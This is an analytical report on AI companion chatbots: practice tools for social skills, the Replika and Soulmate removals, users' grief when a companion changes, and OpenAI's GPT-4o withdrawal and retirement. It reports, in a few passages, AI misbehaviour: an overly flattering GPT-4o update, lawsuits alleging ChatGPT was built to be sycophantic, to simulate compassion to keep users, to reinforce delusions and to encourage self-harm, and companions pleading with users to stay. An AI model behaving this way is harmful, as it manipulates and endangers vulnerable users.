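Some AI tools already follow the clinical model. Noora, a chatbot from Stanford, teaches autistic people to respond with empathy when someone shares a feeling. Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025) describes one exercise, in which Noora makes a statement, such as a complaint about being tired and unable to concentrate. The user first judges whether it is positive, neutral or negative, then writes or speaks a reply. Noora confirms a good reply and gently corrects a poor one. It draws its statements from a pool of 330 that the researchers wrote or checked, rather than generating its own.

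The Stanford team randomly assigned 30 people aged 11 to 35 either to wait or to do ten Noora exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Everyone had a 20-minute video conversation with a person before and after. The share of appropriate empathetic replies rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and hardly changed in the waiting group, according to *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026). In another study, job coaches at a hospital used similar statements in everyday conversation with three autistic interns, and all three replied with more empathy after they started using Noora.

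The Noora study is the clearest sign that practice with an AI can carry over to conversations with people, but its groups were small and it tested one narrow skill. The human partners made the same kind of statement that Noora had trained people to answer. Lynn Koegel, who led the work, told Dolan that Noora "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement".

A larger trial shows how much of the benefit depends on feedback. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports on 968 American adults who each had three four-minute conversations comforting an AI that played someone in trouble, for instance after losing a job. The share who improved by more than measurement error could explain was 2.9% among those who only practised, 9.0% among those who also watched two short teaching videos, 21.6% among those who also got personal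 comments from an AI coach after each conversation, and 26.3% among those who got both. An AI scored the conversations and every partner was an AI, so the trial doesn't show whether participants also got better at comforting people.

Practice without feedback can do harm. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novice counsellors had a 75-minute session with simulated patients. Those who practised alone became less empathetic, by 0.52 standard deviations. Those who also received feedback on their replies ended up 0.72 standard deviations more empathetic than those who practised alone.

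Louie and colleagues trace the decline to the simulated patients, who reacted the same way to empathetic and unempathetic remarks, so the counsellors had no reason to keep being empathetic. But the patients were sceptical of advice, and both groups gave less of it. In effect, the counsellors learned from the patients' reactions, so a companion that responds warmly to everything should teach its user very little about how people respond. This is an inference from trainee counsellors in one short session, and no one in these trials practised for the hundreds of hours that some companion users do.

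### An app that sends students to other people

Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, is partly a companion and partly a practice tool. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, talks it through and then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. The developers wanted it to encourage contact with other people, not only with AI.

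Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to get the app for six weeks or to wait. At the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those who waited, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, slightly faster among those with the app, whose sense of belonging also rose slightly. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ between the groups.

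The social gains were tiny, with standardised coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04. Six of the 12 main outcomes differed at the usual threshold for significance, all by modest margins. If the app had no effect, 12 tests would produce fewer than one false positive on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all six. It is more likely that students reported the benefits they hoped for, since they knew whether they had the app. Two of the study's authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and Julian De Freitas, who also led the short loneliness experiments, advises the company and holds shares in it.

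Cachia and colleagues suspect that acting in the real world produced some of the social benefit. The trial can't confirm this, because no group had the chatbot without its suggestions for real-world activities. When students described in their own words what had helped, 22% credited the chatbot and 8% the activities. A company could cheaply test whether to add such suggestions to a companion by giving them to half its users.

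### Five ingredients and how companions compare

PEERS and exposure therapy share five features: a stated goal, rising difficulty, honest feedback, homework done with other people and a planned end. Some of these features have stronger evidence than others. *Considerations and Perspectives on Interventions to Improve Social Cognition in Adolescents* cites a review in which personal goals and constant links to the teenager's everyday surroundings predicted how well a social skills group worked. Only feedback has direct support from trials that randomly gave it to some people and withheld it from others.

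| Ingredient | In the clinical programmes | Evidence that it matters | In an open-ended companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | One skill a week in PEERS, one feared prediction at a time in exposure | Review of social skills groups | Absent unless the user sets one |
| Rising difficulty | Harder scenes and topics over the weeks | Standard in exposure, but not tested separately in these trials | Usually as easy after a year as on the first day |
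| Honest feedback | Leaders correct a rehearsal, and events test a prediction | Randomised trials by Kumar and colleagues and Louie and colleagues | Mostly praise and agreement |
| Homework with people | Every week in PEERS, between sessions in exposure | Review of social skills groups; the Noora group improved without it | Rare, and some companions plead with the user to stay |
| Planned end | 10 to 16 weeks | Not tested separately | None, and a subscription that renews |

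The table describes a typical companion, but users can change some of its features. For example, asking a chatbot to play a strict examiner and criticise the answers adds a goal, some difficulty and some feedback. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that the people who improved tended to use the AI in a similar way, for suggestions on dealing with others, and kept its limits in mind. They may have been more socially confident to begin with, and the shy people who most need a challenge are probably the least likely to ask for one.

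### One conversation rehearsed twice

Suppose a shy 23-year-old technician has worked four weekends in a row and wants to ask her supervisor for a schedule change. She thinks there is an 80% chance he will get angry, so she has said nothing for a month.

She first tries a practice tool. *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025) describes one, CommCoach, in which the user builds a scenario from a real problem with a coaching agent. Her tool plays a hurried supervisor. On her first attempt she apologises three times, mentions that she is tired and never makes the request, so the supervisor wishes her a good evening and leaves. The coach tells her that he couldn't have known what she wanted. On the second attempt she asks for every other weekend off. He objects that nobody else can cover, and she freezes. On the third she has a swap ready,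 and although he is irritated, she finishes the conversation. The tool then prompts her to have the real conversation by Thursday and report back.

Suppose she takes the same problem to a companion that always agrees. It tells her that she deserves better and that her supervisor is lucky to have her. When she asks it to play him, it agrees to what she wants before she has finished apologising. She feels better, as people in the short experiments did after a 15-minute chat, but she has learned that her apology works and that supervisors give way. If he refuses on Thursday, she won't have practised a reply, and she may take the refusal as proof that she was right to be afraid.

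The companion also leaves her 80% estimate unchanged. With the practice tool, she has learned that she can cope with an irritated reply, and the real conversation will test whether she gets one. With the companion, she may never have Thursday's conversation, because the evening's chat has eased some of the discomfort that was pushing her to act. Or its encouragement may be what gets her to go and see her supervisor. None of the trials here compared the two, so the example shows only how the outcomes could differ.

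### What a regulator would have to keep

The Noora group improved without most of the features that make a chatbot a companion, such as a lasting character, declarations of love and open-ended conversation. A regulator who wanted to preserve only that kind of benefit could remove nearly all companion features and keep a scripted exercise with corrections.

To rehearse a whole conversation with a user, a chatbot has to play a character, but only for the length of a scene, and that character has to be able to refuse, lose interest or take offence. The chatbot needs to remember the user's goal and last attempt, but not everything the user has ever confided. It doesn't need to send unprompted messages, except reminders about homework. These distinctions matter for laws such as New York's, which forbids certain companion features for minors, because a ban on all personas or memory could prevent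 this practice as well as attachment to the chatbot.

Whether to remove affection is less clear. *VChatter* (2025), a system that simulates exposure therapy with AI characters, was based on a survey in which 36 people said such an agent should be supportive and approachable. Ten people then tried it and reported less anxiety and isolation, but ten people are too few to base a rule on. A friendly tone probably helps nervous beginners start, and a company can keep it while removing messages about missing the user. The trials provide no evidence that practice depends on romantic or sexual roleplay, but none of them tested this.

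As far as practice is concerned, this evidence favours targeted design changes over blanket withdrawal. It also counts against protecting at-risk users with an age restriction broad enough to cover practice tools, because clinicians designed PEERS for teenagers and the Noora trial took participants as young as 11. A restriction on open-ended companions that exempted structured practice would let young people keep using these tools.

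The best argument for companions is that they may reach more people than therapy does. Clemmensen and colleagues note that only a third to a half of people with social anxiety disorder seek treatment, partly because asking for help is itself a frightening social encounter. A small benefit to many people can add up to as much as a large benefit to a few. If therapy improved 5 of every 100 shy people by 0.5 standard deviations, a companion that improved 50 of them by 0.05 would do the same total good. But trials have yet to show that open-ended companions improve anyone's social skills by even 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning shy companion users to keep their usual chatbot or switch to a version with goals, criticism and homework, then filming each of them talking to a stranger, as Idris and colleagues did.

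## Two removals in 2023: Replika's erotic roleplay and the Soulmate app

Researchers have had to wait for companies to take companions away before they could study what attached users lose, and two companies did so in 2023. Replika removed only erotic roleplay and kept the app running, while the Soulmate app shut down.

### Seven weeks at Replika

Replika had 2 million users in early 2023, 250,000 of them paying, according to company figures cited in Tong's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* For $69.99 a year, subscribers could make the chatbot a romantic partner and get extras such as voice calls. The app's sexual side was already drawing complaints, and some users told reporters that a chatbot they had found helpful had become sexually aggressive.

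In early February, Italy's data-protection regulator ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data by 23 February or face a fine of up to €20 million. The regulator cited press reports that "minors and emotionally fragile people" could reach sexual content in the app.

During the same days, Replikas began rejecting users' sexual messages with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." According to PC Gamer, Luka published no announcement or patch notes, so users had to work out what had happened by comparing experiences online. About a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group for users reported that the company had confirmed the change.

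Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that neither the Italian order nor investors had prompted the decision, and that she wanted to set safety standards. The Decoder quotes her as saying that the company did not yet see how to make an unfiltered chatbot "really safe for everyone". Replika's response was much broader than the regulator's complaint. Italy was worried about minors and fragile adults, which would have called for age assurance and perhaps limits for users who showed signs of distress, but Replika removed erotic roleplay for all users.

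Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose and had "married" her in the app. After the change, he told Tong, she was "a shell of her former self". He sometimes saw glimpses of the old character before it turned cold again, and he didn't know how to tell anyone around him that he was grieving. On a forum he met a woman who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began to text and roleplay with each other, so he partly replaced the chatbot with a person.

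Luka probably made the removal more painful than it had to be. The refusals came in the companion's own voice, so a change of company policy felt to users like rejection by a partner. The change also affected more than the erotic roleplay Luka meant to remove. Only subscribers had access to that feature, but free users also complained that their Replikas' personalities had changed. One language model produces persona, affection and roleplay, so a filter on one can alter the others.

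Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that on 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the earlier version. In a post quoted by Vice, she wrote that for some of them Replika had been "the most supportive relationship you have ever experienced". Newer users could not switch, and Kuyda said that the app would not support erotic content in future.

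Intentionally or not, Replika ended up withdrawing the feature in a less disruptive way. A company that closes a feature to new users and keeps it for existing ones avoids nearly all of the harm of taking it away, because new users have nothing to lose. But existing users who are being harmed stay exposed, including, unless the company also checks ages, any minors who signed up before the cut-off.

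### What users wrote after the change

Julian De Freitas, who led the short loneliness experiments, and his colleagues used the Replika removal to study attachment. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. They used software to label each post as positive, negative or neutral, and compared posts from before 3 February with those from that day on.

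| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with terms suggesting poor mental health | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts, a better measure than the count because the total number of posts quadrupled, rose from about 25% to 38%. De Freitas and his colleagues found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor the usual complaints about updates explain it. Positive posts also increased, but many were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting around the filter.

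The researchers checked the software by reading 100 of the posts it had labelled as sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it to changes in the user's Replika and 40 described losing the Replika entirely. About a third of the labels were therefore doubtful.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the removal. The Italian order came at almost the same moment and gave users another reason to worry about the app. Different people may also have been posting before and after. If contented users who had never written on Reddit came to the forum to complain, the share of negative posts would rise even if none of the existing posters felt worse. Signs of serious trouble became nearly five times as common, but still appeared in only about one post in 150, while about one in 30 mentioned refunds.

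In a separate survey, Replika users from the app's online communities rated how close they felt to their companion, how much support it gave them and how satisfied they were with the relationship. They ranked Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member on all three measures. These users were also unusual in feeling no closer to colleagues and acquaintances than to apps and brands.

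The team recruited another 120 users with the help of Replika's chief executive and asked them to imagine that various things in their lives had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, they rated their expected mourning at 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing their Replika as by losing a favourite app (both 75). A company that asked its users only about disappointment could therefore miss the mourning and conclude that a companion was like any other app.

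### Whether it is still the same companion

De Freitas and his colleagues suspected that users grieve because they believe the companion they knew has been replaced by another, which the researchers call identity discontinuity. A friend who becomes forgetful is still the same friend, but one who turns cold and cruel may seem like a different person.

To test the idea, they randomly assigned 320 users of various companion apps to imagine one of four updates. The companion stayed the same in two of the updates, while in the other two it lost interest in deep conversation and rejected the user's attempts to spend time together. One update in each pair also let users return to the original companion.

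| Imagined update | Mourning, no way back | Mourning, with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning by about a quarter when the companion had turned cold. When nothing had changed, it doubled mourning, though from a low level. De Freitas and his colleagues suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden change. A company therefore has reason to offer this option only when it has changed something users care about.

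People also judged the cold companion to be much less like the original, and a statistical analysis suggested that this judgement accounted for much of the mourning. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups because the researchers randomly assigned the coldness but not the judgement. Some other reaction could have caused both the judgement and the mourning.

A further experiment with 302 users tested imagined updates that improved the companion. Users reported slightly more mourning when the companion understood language better than when nothing changed (21 against 14). Mourning rose to 40 when the companion could also talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Users evidently judge an update by its effect on the relationship, so their idea of an improvement may differ from an engineer's.

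In a supplementary study, participants thought that removing erotic roleplay or making the companion cold would change its identity more than removing its facial expressions would. This suggests that dropping the "I miss you" messages might do little harm if the companion stayed warm in conversation, but a lot if users read the silence as indifference. A company could test this on a few users before changing the product for everyone. However, all the participants in these experiments were only imagining a loss.

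### Soulmate's last week

Soulmate's users lost the whole app, but they had time to say goodbye, which Replika's users did not. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that Soulmate's users learned in late September 2023 that they had about a week left. Scientific American puts the warning at a few days.

The warning also gave Jaime Banks time to set up a study. She saw talk of the shutdown online, got ethical approval from Syracuse University within about 24 hours and asked for participants on the users' forum. Syracuse University reports that she surveyed 60 people. A few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Many told her they had subscribed after a loss or a period of isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic. For them, the closure removed something they had found hard to get from other people.

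None of the people Banks spoke to believed the chatbot was a person, but they understood its end in different ways. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of her findings, users moved between seeing the loss as technology becoming outdated, as the end of a relationship and as a literal death. Some held digital funerals. One man told Banks he hoped his companion, Anne, could come back.

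These interpretations suggest different kinds of help. Someone who sees the closure as the end of a piece of software may want a refund and a list of alternatives, while someone who sees it as a death may want a ceremony, or for other people to take the grief seriously. Banks warns that people may grieve without support if those around them don't recognise the loss as legitimate, as happened to Butterworth in Denver. Many Soulmate users supported one another on forums.

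Advance notice evidently did not prevent grief among Soulmate users, but these two cases cannot show how much it helped. Soulmate's closure was announced and complete, whereas Replika's change was unannounced and partial, and Luka later reversed much of it. Even if researchers had measured distress on the same scale in both groups, they could not have separated the effect of notice from the effect of finality.

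A closer comparison has since become possible in China, where rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Two large chatbots dropped their companion features that day. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba's Qwen shut them down immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before deleting them. Regulators had issued the rules in April, so Qwen could have given its users some warning too. Researchers could survey both groups to compare users who faced the same law on the same date with very different amounts of notice, although Doubao's offer to let users move their characters would still complicate the result.

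### Why some people keep trying to repair the loss

Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab have made the broadest study of how people react when a companion changes or disappears. In January 2026 they downloaded 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums, and 307,717 remained after they discarded deleted and empty ones. An OpenAI language model flagged 86,551 of these as possibly about "discontinuation", the researchers' term for any event that disrupts someone's connection to a companion, whether the company, the user or an outside circumstance causes it. They coded about 800 of the flagged posts by hand, in rounds of about 100, and stopped when two rounds in a row added nothing new to their categories.

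The larger number, 86,551 flagged posts, is not a count of losses. In a test on 500 posts, the model flagged 68, and the researchers agreed with 41 of those. It flagged 28% of the full collection, about twice the share in the test, so many of the 86,551 are probably about something else. Around 84% came from the Character.AI forum, which also makes the collection unrepresentative of companion users.

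In the 800 posts, many users spoke as though three parties were involved: themselves, the companion, and the platform that hosts it. One wrote of a companion that had changed platforms, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." This way of thinking lets people blame the platform and go on trusting the companion. When a safety update makes the chatbot colder, such users conclude that the real companion is still there but trapped, and they try to rescue it by pasting in old chat logs, rewriting the instructions that define its personality, or rebuilding it on another service.

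Users who blamed the companion itself, by contrast, saw its new behaviour as its own choice or a permanent change of character, and rarely tried to undo it. Reactions also depended on how strongly users thought of the chatbot as a person. Those who gave it a name and called it a partner wrote of heartbreak, while those who called it "it" mostly wrote of annoyance.

The finding most relevant to regulators is that people who believed the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship, accept its end and move on. People who believed they could reverse the change kept trying to, sometimes long after they had stopped expecting success. One user kept reloading archived conversations, watched the companion fail each time and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Poonsiriwong and colleagues connect this group to ambiguous loss, a term from grief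 psychology for a loss that someone can neither confirm nor rule out, as when a relative goes missing.

Users who believe a loss is reversible may be right, though. The Replika users who refused to accept the February change got their companions back in March, probably in part because they complained, and OpenAI later restored GPT-4o after a similar outcry. Users of other products learn from each reversal that protest works, so a company that announces a final ending must be both willing to keep its word and likely to be believed. The belief may also result from grief rather than cause it, since the people who miss a companion most have the strongest motive to think they can recover it.

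In the experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues, a way back to the old companion reduced mourning. Those participants could definitely return, whereas the forum users were only hoping to. Both results are consistent with the idea that uncertainty prolongs distress and that a clear answer, whether yes or no, helps. But if a company removes a capability because it harms people and then lets everyone return to it, it prevents no harm to those who do.

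### Do people who choose to leave fare better?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that users who ended the relationship themselves reached closure more easily, did less to repair the relationship and were more likely to move on. One user who had become dependent made rules against going back, sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement character. Another realised through conversations with a companion that they were transgender, came out in real life and then chose to stop because they no longer wanted to hide "in a digital space".

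But their summary table contradicts the claim. It sorts the posts into seven patterns and gives the usual response for each. For both patterns in which the user ended the relationship, the response is "Attempt fixing / Stuck in the loop", the same as for users whose companions a company had changed. The table also gives this response for the one pattern in which users saw the loss as final, although the text says those users tended towards acceptance. It mentions moving on only for a pattern in which the user believes the AI broke up with them.

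The table also lists the finality of user-initiated endings as ambiguous, while the text attributes their better outcomes to users knowing that the ending is final. The table entry is most likely a copying error, since a column with almost the same entry in every row would serve little purpose. Even so, the paper supports its claim only with a few vivid quoted posts, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that such endings were less common in their material.

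Even if the claim is right, a company might not get the same result by asking users to choose an ending. People who leave by choice are usually ready to leave, as the Character.AI users who stopped within a year probably were, but someone who clicks "end this relationship" because the app will close on Friday has little choice.

### Designing an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companies plan a companion's ending from the start, and drew sample screens to show how. The companion in these screens is a cloud, because people expect clouds to form and disperse, and because a cloud encourages less romantic attachment than a human face.

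- **Closure.** The app makes the ending explicit. When a user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, it invites them to consider finishing. The companion describes the relationship as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end", and a short farewell acknowledges that it mattered and that it was not a human bond.
- **Restoration.** The app helps the user to alternate between mourning and getting on with life, which a well-known model of bereavement treats as the healthy pattern. It might review what the user has learned and then suggest something new.
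- **Practice.** Roleplay happens in a clearly labelled mode with a visible exit button, and a discussion of what to try with real people follows.
- **Relatedness.** The app prompts the user to write to a friend, and provides the box to write in.

They also advise companies to assess how users are likely to interpret an update before releasing it. They suggest phasing features out gradually, perhaps running the old and new versions in parallel, and letting the companion acknowledge the coming change in conversation. They recommend letting users export a readable record of their chats.

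Several of these ideas fit the clinical programmes for social skills, which also have a planned end and homework with other people. But nobody has tested the designs, and some could work against each other. Users could keep an exported chat log as a memento, but they could also use it to rebuild the character on a riskier service. When a companion proposes an ending, the user may experience it like the AI-initiated breakups that distressed people in the same study. An app may also tell users they are ready for human friendship when they have no friends available. Poonsiriwong and colleagues accept that some people have no human alternative, and say they do not want to remove what may be a user's only support.

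The most practical proposals for a regulator are probably those that don't depend on a theory of grief. A rule could require advance notice, a plain statement of whether the change is permanent, and a message from the company in its own name instead of a refusal in the companion's voice. Each would cost little. An urgent danger, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, would be an exception to the notice requirement, because a month's notice would mean another month of exposure.

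### What forum posts leave unknown

Forum posts are good evidence that removal distresses some users and of the forms that distress takes, but poor evidence of how common it is. De Freitas and his colleagues collected posts from 3,784 people, which is 0.2% of Replika's 2 million users, or 1.5% of its subscribers if all 3,784 subscribed. Some of these people were not distressed, and many distressed users surely never posted. Banks heard from 60 of Soulmate's thousands of users, all volunteers. The true share of users in distress could be a few percent or a large minority.

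The posts also don't show how long the distress lasted. The negative mood in the Replika forums persisted for nearly a month, but the data stop at the end of February, so it may have faded in March or continued until the restoration. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied single posts and did not follow anyone from loss to recovery. Duration can decide whether a removal is worthwhile. For example, a user's well-being might fall by 2 points out of 10 after a removal, then recover to 0.2 points above where it would have been if she had kept the companion. After she recovered, that gain would take 40 weeks to make up for a four-week drop and five years to make up for a six-month one.

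People who end up better off after a removal are the hardest to identify. A man who returns to his bowls club after losing his companion has little reason to post about it on a companion forum, and a woman who is relieved that her chatbot has stopped making sexual advances may keep using it without comment. Nobody measured the harm that Replika's change prevented, although Kuyda gave harm as the reason for it. These studies therefore describe in detail what users lost but provide almost no evidence of how the removals helped people.

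A company could measure both the benefits lost and the harms prevented by removing a capability in stages and choosing at random which users lose it first. It would survey everyone beforehand and at intervals afterwards, comparing users who had lost the capability with those who still had it. This appears technically possible, since Replika has offered some of its users the old version alongside the new one since March 2023. It would be wrong to leave half the users exposed to a serious and immediate danger for the sake of the comparison. But when a capability's overall effect is in doubt, a delay of a few weeks would do little harm, and the company would learn how many people a removal hurts, for how long, and whether anyone benefits.

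## GPT-4o in ChatGPT, from removal and return to retirement

After the losses at the companion apps Replika and Soulmate, a larger one happened in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. GPT-4o answered most ChatGPT users from May 2024, and many of them liked its warmth. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, returned it to paying users within days, began sending their emotional messages to other models in September, and retired it in February 2026. These changes are the closest thing to a comparison of the three options within one company, although OpenAI didn't plan them as one.

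### Six months of changes

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other successor to the original ChatGPT model. It was already controversial by April 2025, when OpenAI reversed an update that had made it too flattering and agreeable.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. When users reopened old GPT-4o conversations, GPT-5 answered instead (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told angry users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

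| Date | What OpenAI did | Nearest option | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o without notice | Blanket withdrawal | All ChatGPT users |
| 8–12 August 2025 | Brought it back | Partial reversal | Paying users only |
| September 2025 | Began switching some emotional messages to other models | At-risk restriction | Anyone whose message set off the detector |
| 3 October 2025 | Retrained the default model to respond better to distress | Targeted design change | Users of the default model |
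| 13 February 2026 | Removed GPT-4o after 15 days' notice | Blanket withdrawal | Paying users who still chose it |

Fifteen days' warning for GPT-4o barely counts as "plenty of notice". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that in May 2026 the company gave 30 days' warning before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3, a model built for hard reasoning problems. GPT-4o, which people had mourned in public, got the shortest warning of the three, though its users had known since August that it might be retired.

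The effects of these changes are hard to separate because each step affected a different group of people, the replacement model kept improving, and the retraining came only a few weeks after rerouting began. One useful comparison was possible in August, when free users lost GPT-4o for good and paying users got it back. Surveys of both groups that autumn could have shown whether restoring the model prevented lasting distress, although the results might have been skewed because the most attached free users could get it back by subscribing, for as little as $20 a month according to VentureBeat.

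### OpenAI's reasons and the lawsuits

In its retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI said it was retiring the model because newer models now had better personalities, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

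The announcement gave no safety reason, although OpenAI had already raised safety concerns about GPT-4o. Shortly before the first removal, the company wrote that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a post that Willison quotes. Later that month, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. If safety was part of the reason for the retirement, users deserved to know, because people who believe they are losing a friend to simplify a menu have good reason to oppose the decision.

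By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven filed in California in early November 2025, with claims that included wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* points out that OpenAI has not said the cases prompted the retirement.

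State governments also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer, and that it reinforced delusions and sometimes encouraged self-harm. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. The October suits concern ChatGPT as a whole and came eight months after GPT-4o's retirement, so removing the model did not end the company's legal trouble.

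OpenAI replied that it already has protections for young users. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or getting things done, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The average doesn't rebut the states' complaint, because a few teenagers could still be using ChatGPT for hours a day. If 99 teenagers used it for ten minutes a day and one used it for six hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

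The lawsuits also give the company a lopsided incentive. People who believe a chatbot harmed them or killed a relative can sue for large sums, while people who lose a chatbot mostly don't ask for money. In Wu's collection of protest posts, only 311 of the 27,560 that made a demand asked for compensation or a similar remedy. A company that follows its legal risk will therefore tend to count the harm a model causes but overlook what users lose when it removes the model.

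### What the protesters objected to

Users organised their protest on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, a period that covers both the removal and the return. Two researchers read and labelled every post. About 27% showed emotional attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a friend or a source of comfort, and about 13% showed that the user depended on it for work. About 6% showed both. One user who had named the companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

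Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these private grievances into a collective protest. To test this, Lai used word searches to identify posts about losing a choice and posts about rights. Of the posts that mentioned any loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. The share rose to 52% among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief were about equally common whether or not a post complained of being forced.

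This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the 52% is only 16 of 31 posts. The word lists also seem to overlap. "Removed without consent" is among the examples of lost choice and "consent" is among the examples of rights language, so one phrase could put a post in both groups. The search for lost choice caught only about a tenth of the posts that human readers had placed in that category. Someone who writes "forced" is also likely to write "rights", whichever idea came first. Lai presents the result as an association and treats the pattern in the 31 posts as only suggestive.

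The 1,482 posts also came from just 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them. Like the Replika forum posts, these posts are poor evidence of how common attachment was among all users.

Wu followed the same hashtag for eight months, to the end of March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and has so far only partly checked its accuracy. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility and 42% called for the model's return.

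Posting peaked around the February retirement, which came with two weeks' warning, rather than in August, when there was none. This happened even though far fewer people were using GPT-4o by February, which suggests that notice alone may not prevent a backlash. However, the campaign had been organising for six months and had already won once, so the February peak may reflect its strength more than users' distress. Posting then declined gradually but had not stopped by the end of March.

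### Where the users could go

Few protesters talked about moving to another service. Alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify, and Lai also found few accounts of migration. Lai argues that these users identified the companion with the model itself, so moving a stored personality to another company, as some Soulmate users did, made no sense to them.

The users may have been right that nothing could replace GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, an OpenAI developer explained that a model's character depends partly on chance events in training, so the company could not recreate GPT-4o's personality even if it wanted to. This limits how much targeted design changes can help people who are already attached, because even a warm model with better judgment would be unfamiliar to them.

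Users could still reach GPT-4o through third-party services, because OpenAI left the model available to software developers. TechRadar quotes an AI educator, Kyle Balmer, who recommended such services. They probably lacked the distress rerouting that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, so the retirement may have moved some of the most attached users to a riskier version of the same companion. Four days after the retirement, Wu notes, OpenAI also withdrew the developer version that most closely matched ChatGPT's GPT-4o, leaving only older ones.

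### Why 0.1% of users can matter so much

The 0.1% figure is a small share of users, but TechRadar estimated that it amounted to around 800,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. The true number depends on details that OpenAI didn't give, such as whether the percentage refers to daily or weekly users.

The 0.1% is a share of all users, including free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, it would be 2% of those who had the choice. Rerouting may also have lowered the figure, because users who chose GPT-4o for emotional conversations but kept getting another model's replies had less reason to keep choosing it.

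More importantly, the percentage only counts people, while net welfare depends on how much each person gains or loses. Suppose a million people have access to an old model and 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, are deeply attached to it. Removing it lowers each attached user's well-being by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and everyone else's by a hundredth of a point. The attached users lose 20,000 points in total and the other 999,000 lose 9,990, so 0.1% of users bear about two-thirds of the loss.

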